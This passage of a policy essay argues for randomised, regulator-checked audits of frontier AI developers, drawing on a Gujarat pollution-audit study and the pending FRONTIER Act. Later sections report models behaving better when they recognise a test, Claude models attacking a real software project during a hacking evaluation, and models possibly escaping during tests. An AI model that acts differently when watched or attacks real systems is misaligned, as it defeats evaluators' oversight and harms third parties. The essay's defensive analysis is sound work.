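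The factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the cut came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because only the dirtiest factories risked serious penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

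Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered. The average effect on pollution comes partly from a few extremely dirty factories, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

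A public body could keep a list of approved AI evaluators, randomly assign one to each developer, and pay the evaluators from a levy on developers. Other experts would repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests. Learning how an AI company works takes months, so each assignment should last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this.

Nobody can re-measure a model's danger the way they can re-measure sulphur dioxide, because two competent teams could test the same model and disagree. But a second team can repeat narrower checks, such as whether monitoring software was running. For checks that can't be repeated, a regulator could plant faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the help of one or two people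 at the company, a regulator could switch off the monitoring in a few harmless test environments and pay evaluators partly according to how many of those environments they found.

Developers would also object to showing their trade secrets to an outsider they hadn't chosen. That is a fair concern, and letting each developer reject one candidate, with written reasons, would deal with much of it.

### Would licensing be enough?

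The main AI safety bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill's strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers must hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports only to a committee of the company's own board.

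To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. Commerce must revoke the licence if the plan proves misleading, or if models the verifier approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would only have to register with Commerce, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI,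 who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Something very similar happened in Gujarat, where auditors sold audits for less than the measurements cost.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's published position, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company would make clearer that states keep a role in setting those standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and is unconvinced that the company has grasped the main criticism.

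There is a case for light registration because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. A demanding licence could shut out new evaluators, and it also gives an administration a way to exclude those it dislikes. But the draft had no standards at all, and a short list of requirements for competence and independence would carry much less of that risk.

Licensing verifiers is probably useful, but it isn't enough while the developer chooses and pays the verifier and nobody repeats the work. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports licensing, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the threat of losing a licence will keep them honest. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. However, verifiers compete to give customers what they want, and a developer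 may want an easy audit. Gujarat's auditors had licences they could lose, yet 29% of the readings at factories that hired them were falsely reported as within the limit.

The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". If officials used this power at random, instead of waiting for signs of trouble, it would work much like the re-measurements in Gujarat. But if six companies qualified and each had two reports a year, repeating 20% of the reports would mean only two or three repeats a year. Commerce would learn more by repeating a fifth of the individual tests within every report.

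### Grading the audit

The term "independent audit" can cover anything from a year of work inside a company's offices to a review of policies sent by email. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between audits. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification meant to hold up even against deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

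Unlike a maturity model, these levels grade the audit rather than the company. A badly run developer could have an AAL-4 audit in which the auditor finds many problems. A staged rule could therefore require stronger audits as models become more dangerous, without implying that a higher level means a safer company. Buyers may well misread the level anyway. People already confuse compliance with security, and a company with a clean AAL-1 audit has a strong incentive to advertise it as proof of safety. The rule could require companies to publish the auditor's main findings wherever they advertise the level.

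### Assessors and standards before deadlines

The Defense Department set dates for CMMC and then ran short of assessors. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by starting the duty to hire a verifier one year after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. GAO would also report to Congress every year on how many verifiers there are and how much work they can take on.

This is a good idea with two flaws. One small verifier with room for only one client would start the countdown for every company. And if Commerce never licensed a verifier, the duty would never begin. The second risk is real because a new under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and a LessWrong post argues that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

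A better rule would start the duty when licensed verifiers can take on every developer it covers, or two years after the law passes, whichever comes first. If there still weren't enough verifiers by then, the government could assess the most capable models itself through its existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026 that would strengthen the centre, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The centre would face the usual shortage of skilled staff, and its first assessments might be shallow, but developers would know they couldn't avoid assessment by waiting.

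Standards are harder to prepare in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily give opposite answers. Commerce could run a trial year in which two verifiers assess the same developer without penalties, then publish where they disagreed. It could write fixed standards for the questions they agreed on and leave the others to judgement until the methods improve. The trial would delay the standards by a year, which is a long time in AI, so the existing reporting duties should apply in the meantime.

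### Testing safeguards directly

FedRAMP providers could pass by explaining their controls in writing, and Anthropic's screening software for weapons questions had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. To catch such failures, evaluators should test safeguards directly.

For example, an evaluator could open ordinary customer accounts and use them each month to try 500 ways of getting forbidden help from a model. The evaluator would publish the share of attempts that the safeguards blocked and how long the developer took to fix the weaknesses that let the others through. The rule could also set a repair deadline of a few days, as CISA does for the most dangerous software flaws.

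The developer would soon start training its safeguards on the evaluator's questions, and the score would rise faster than safety did. The evaluator should replace many of the questions every month and report the results for new and old questions separately. If the safeguards block 99% of the old questions but only 70% of the new ones, the developer has mostly trained them to block the specific questions on the test.

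### Triggers and changes to thresholds

Fixed deadlines apply regardless of how dangerous a model is, but a capability trigger fails if nobody finds the capability. A rule could combine the two by requiring safeguards as soon as a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or 90 days after training ends if no outside test has shown that the model is below it. Anthropic accepted a similar burden of proof for Claude Opus 4.

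A deadline could lead to hurried tests, which Anthropic said had happened when it was testing every three months. But the 90-day deadline would limit only how long a model could go without safeguards. A developer that needed six months to test properly could take six months with the safeguards on.

Companies can also change a threshold when a model gets close to it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers change their safety frameworks and publish a reason up to 30 days afterwards. Under that rule, Anthropic could have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 and explained why three weeks after the release. Requiring notice beforehand would help, but a ban on loosening thresholds would go too far, because some are badly drawn. A simpler rule would make the developer report results under both the old and the new threshold for the next year. Readers could then see whether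 the change had made a difference, and no official would have to decide whether it was justified.

The government's own thresholds need similar care. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Commerce could raise that number but not lower it. Commerce would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but those gains are a reason to lower the number, because developers will need fewer calculations to build an equally dangerous model. If Congress worries that officials will extend the law to small companies, it could let them lower the computing threshold while leaving the revenue and spending thresholds as they are.

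### Penalties for false statements

Defence contractors could post false scores with little chance of a penalty. The FRONTIER Act would make it illegal for a developer to knowingly give false information in the safety report it publishes with each new model, with a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. MORSECORP knowingly left a false statement in place for 11 months and settled for $4.6 million. Under the Act, a developer that did the same could owe up to about $330 million if a court counted every day.

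The bill sets the same maximum penalty for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. An engineer who records that monitoring has been off for a month may therefore expose the company to as much legal risk as one who lies about it. Courts would probably treat the two differently, but the law could make the distinction explicit. A developer that reports its own failure within 72 hours and fixes it on time might pay nothing, while one that hides the failure would pay a daily penalty. Companies could abuse this by repeatedly reporting the same failure, so the exemption should apply only once to each kind of failure.

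The bill also forbids verifiers to lie, but it sets no fine for them. They could be sued over a catastrophe only if their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is sensible, because no small nonprofit could risk being liable for a pandemic. The main sanction is therefore the loss of a licence, and if there were only three verifiers, officials would hesitate to revoke one. Smaller penalties would be easier to use. In Gujarat, for example, the least accurate auditors earned a third less than the most accurate.

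### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike CMMC, the strictest AI rules would cover only a handful of companies, so the main shortage would be of expertise and access. Few people can assess an advanced model, and they can do little without access to the company's systems. Many of them have worked for the companies they would assess, so a strict independence rule could exclude some of the few people able to do the work. By early 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. A verifier with similar funding might struggle to prove its independence from the industry, even if its donors wanted more scrutiny.

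Having so few AI companies also makes it harder to learn what works. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of factories, but nobody can draw firm conclusions from splitting six AI companies into two groups. Reputation may matter more in such a small market, since everyone would hear about a careless evaluator. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably kept reporting honest without oversight.

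An AI developer could also replace its main model several times during the three years that a CMMC certificate lasts. This is a good reason to audit the company's practices as well as each model, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in a conversation published by Lawfare. How a company controls access to its models probably changes more slowly than the models do.

A more serious difference is that computer security has measures known to work. Multi-factor authentication, for example, stops many attacks. No equivalent measure reliably gives a model good intentions, and METR's review of Anthropic suggests that bad intentions are hard to detect. A list of 110 required alignment controls would mostly produce paperwork. For now, regulators should ask developers to show evidence of alignment and let outsiders challenge it, and should keep fixed requirements for things engineers understand,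 such as access, monitoring and isolation.

Unlike servers, AI models might behave better when they detect a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars ran their pollution controls fully only during official tests, and Rozenshtein and Brundage call the similar difficulty with AI the "Volkswagen problem". In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an example from its investigation of a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In replays, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better behaviour and better recognition of tests would both lower the attack rate, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that the newer models are safer.

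The institute also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Questioning a model about its values is a kind of self-attestation, and here it was a poor guide to what the model did. In Gujarat, factories that knew the date of an audit could run their cleaning equipment that day, and unannounced visits solved this problem. Unannounced tests may not be enough for AI, since a model can recognise a test from its content. Evaluators could also examine a random sample of what models do in ordinary use, with customers' details removed, but dangerous opportunities are rare in ordinary use, so the sample would have to be enormous.

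CISA's patching list works because it includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. A rule against engineered pandemics can't wait for one to happen. The best substitute for evidence from actual attacks is to collect reports of near misses, and the FRONTIER Act does this better than California's law. It counts any loss of control over a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, and requires a report within 72 hours. Near misses can still mislead, because a model that escapes by accident during a test may behave differently from one that has been planning to escape.

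### A worked example: protecting model weights

Protecting a model's weights from theft is one of the AI duties most like ordinary cybersecurity, so the federal experience should apply well. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to describe how they secure their weights and leaves the minimum requirements to later regulations. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says developers should guard against threats from inside and outside the company and test their defences regularly. Neither divides these duties into stages. The table shows one way to do that, using invented numbers that a regulator would need to test.

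| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training passes 10²⁶ calculations | An outside test finds serious help with biological weapons, or 90 days pass after training without a test that rules it out | The model can do most of the developer's own research, or 90 days pass after training without a test that rules it out |
| Test | Look for copies of the weights missing from the inventory, and try to open the weights from 50 random staff accounts | Hired attackers get an ordinary employee's password and 30 days to steal a decoy file | As in Stage 2, but a trusted engineer plays a bribed insider |
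| Assessor | A licensed firm that the developer chooses, with a government team repeating a fifth of the checks | A licensed firm drawn by lot and paid from a levy | A government team with outside specialists |
| Deadline | 60 days after the trigger | Before release, or within 60 days of the trigger for internal use | Before anyone outside a small test team uses the model |
| If the developer fails | 30 days to fix it, then daily fines | No release until it passes a new test | Use only on an isolated network until it passes |

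The decoy file would be as large as the real weights and have the same protections, so the attackers could try to steal it without putting the model at risk. The assessor would publish how far the attackers got and how long the defenders took to notice.

A single clean result wouldn't prove much. If attackers of this quality succeeded one time in five, the developer would pass a single test 80% of the time and three in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Assuming the tests were independent, regulators would need 14 clean results to be 95% confident that the attackers' success rate was below one in five. Regulators should therefore repeat the Stage 2 test several times a year and give more weight to near successes than to whether the developer passed.

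At Stage 1, the easiest way to cheat is to leave something off the inventory. A developer might list the finished model but not a version saved a week before training ended, which would be almost as valuable to a thief. The rule should cover every version that keeps most of the model's abilities, and the assessor should search the developer's storage for very large files instead of starting from the developer's list. A developer might also stop its main training run just short of 10²⁶ calculations and continue under another name. The FRONTIER Act prevents some of this by counting later training towards the total.

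At Stage 2, a developer could test its model half-heartedly, fail to find the dangerous ability and avoid the trigger. Outside testers should therefore try to get the best performance out of the model themselves. The developer could also limit what the attackers may do, for instance by forbidding them to trick staff or to touch the cloud company that stores the weights. Some limits are necessary, because testers shouldn't break into a cloud service that hospitals use. The assessor should publish each limit next to the result, so that a developer can't present a narrow test as a full one.

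Stage 3 might be impossible to pass. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard, and a company that has to give dozens of engineers access to a model may have no reliable way to stop one who works for a foreign government. If every developer failed, they would all press the regulator to make the test easier. A developer that fails Stage 3 must therefore keep the model on an isolated network, but is not banned from using it. The considerable inconvenience would give the developer a strong reason to solve the problem.

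The government would also need the power to impose that restriction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model's internal use, initially for up to 45 days, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to persuade a federal court first. Neither power fits well, because weak security doesn't always pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The law would have to make failing the test sufficient grounds for the restriction.

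The most effective way for a developer to evade the test would be to get customers to depend on the model before testing is finished. Microsoft's GCC High was in use across the government by the time FedRAMP's reviewers could have refused it. Stages 2 and 3 therefore require the test before release or wide internal use, when a refusal would still disrupt very few people. The rule should define release by the number of people who can use the model, because a developer could otherwise avoid the test by calling a launch to a million people a "research preview".
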